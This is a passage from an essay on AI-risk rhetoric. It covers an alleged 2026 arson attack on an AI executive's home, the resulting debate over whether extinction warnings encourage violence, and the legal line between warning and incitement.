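The industry might support such a body out of self-interest. Larry Stapleton, the editorial's optimist, observes that European software companies want regulation because they fear lawsuits and expect customers to avoid technology without clear rules. Companies can have these concerns without believing that AI could cause extinction. But a company that mainly wants to reassure its customers may be content with rules that look stricter than they are.

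### The attack of April 2026 and the argument about rhetoric

Some critics say that the projections' alarming language encourages violence, a more serious charge than distraction. They point to an attack on Sam Altman's home.

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, alleges that a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses in San Francisco at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026. The houses belonged to the chief executive of an AI company. The Molotov cocktail set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. the man allegedly hit the glass doors of the company's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document with a section titled "Some more words on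 the matter of our impending extinction". In the document, he wrote of killing or trying to kill the chief executive and listed the names and addresses of other AI executives and investors.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), announced charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes Molotov cocktails. The defendant is presumed innocent unless convicted. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) reports that he also faces local charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. In July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack.

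Within a week, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, linked the attack to the wider debate. "Some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible," he said, adding that spreading such ideas has consequences (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). He criticised both people who promise a life of leisure by the sea and "doomers", who he said have a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, went further, concluding from the accused's online posts that talk of existential risk had shaped "a long radicalization process", the NonZero Newsletter reported.

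Other commentators thought Lehane was in no position to complain. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* replied that AI executives had spread the warnings themselves, partly as a sales tactic, and were now telling everyone to calm down. Altman had indeed signed the Statement on AI Risk. om.co's *eat your words* (2026) accused Lehane of shifting the blame, as political operatives do. But the charge of hypocrisy doesn't settle whether Lehane was right about the effect of the warnings. If warnings did contribute to the attack, those from executives may have contributed too.

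The argument for a link has some force. Someone who is certain that a few named people are about to kill everyone may conclude that killing them would be self-defence. The document suggests that the accused was thinking about extinction. It doesn't establish that warnings caused the attack, because a person in a psychotic state may seize on whatever frightening idea is available. People can also be angry at AI without believing it will cause extinction. Angelo also describes a shooting at the home of an Indiana city councilman who had supported a data centre. The councilman said the attacker fired 13 bullets and left a sign reading "no data centers".

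Millions of Americans think AI is likely to cause human extinction, and almost none of them attack anyone, so the risk that any one listener will turn violent must be extremely small. But Price's rule applies to campaigners' own words too, so even a small chance of provoking a murder is worth taking seriously, especially when a message reaches 100 million people.

American law distinguishes warning from incitement. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may punish people for advocating violence only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A forecast of extinction that ends with a request for legislation does not come close to meeting that test. A document that urges people to kill executives and lists their addresses is a call to violence, whether or not a court would find the violence imminent.

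A legal warning can still be careless. People who issue one can say how uncertain they are, suggest something lawful that a frightened listener can do, and avoid presenting one executive as the cause of the danger. If competition between companies drives the risk, as Hendrycks argues, then blaming one executive is also inaccurate, and attacking that person would leave the danger in place. Staying silent would be irresponsible for someone with good reason to expect a disaster. The engineers who warned about *Challenger*'s seals would have been wrong to keep quiet for fear that someone might attack a NASA manager.
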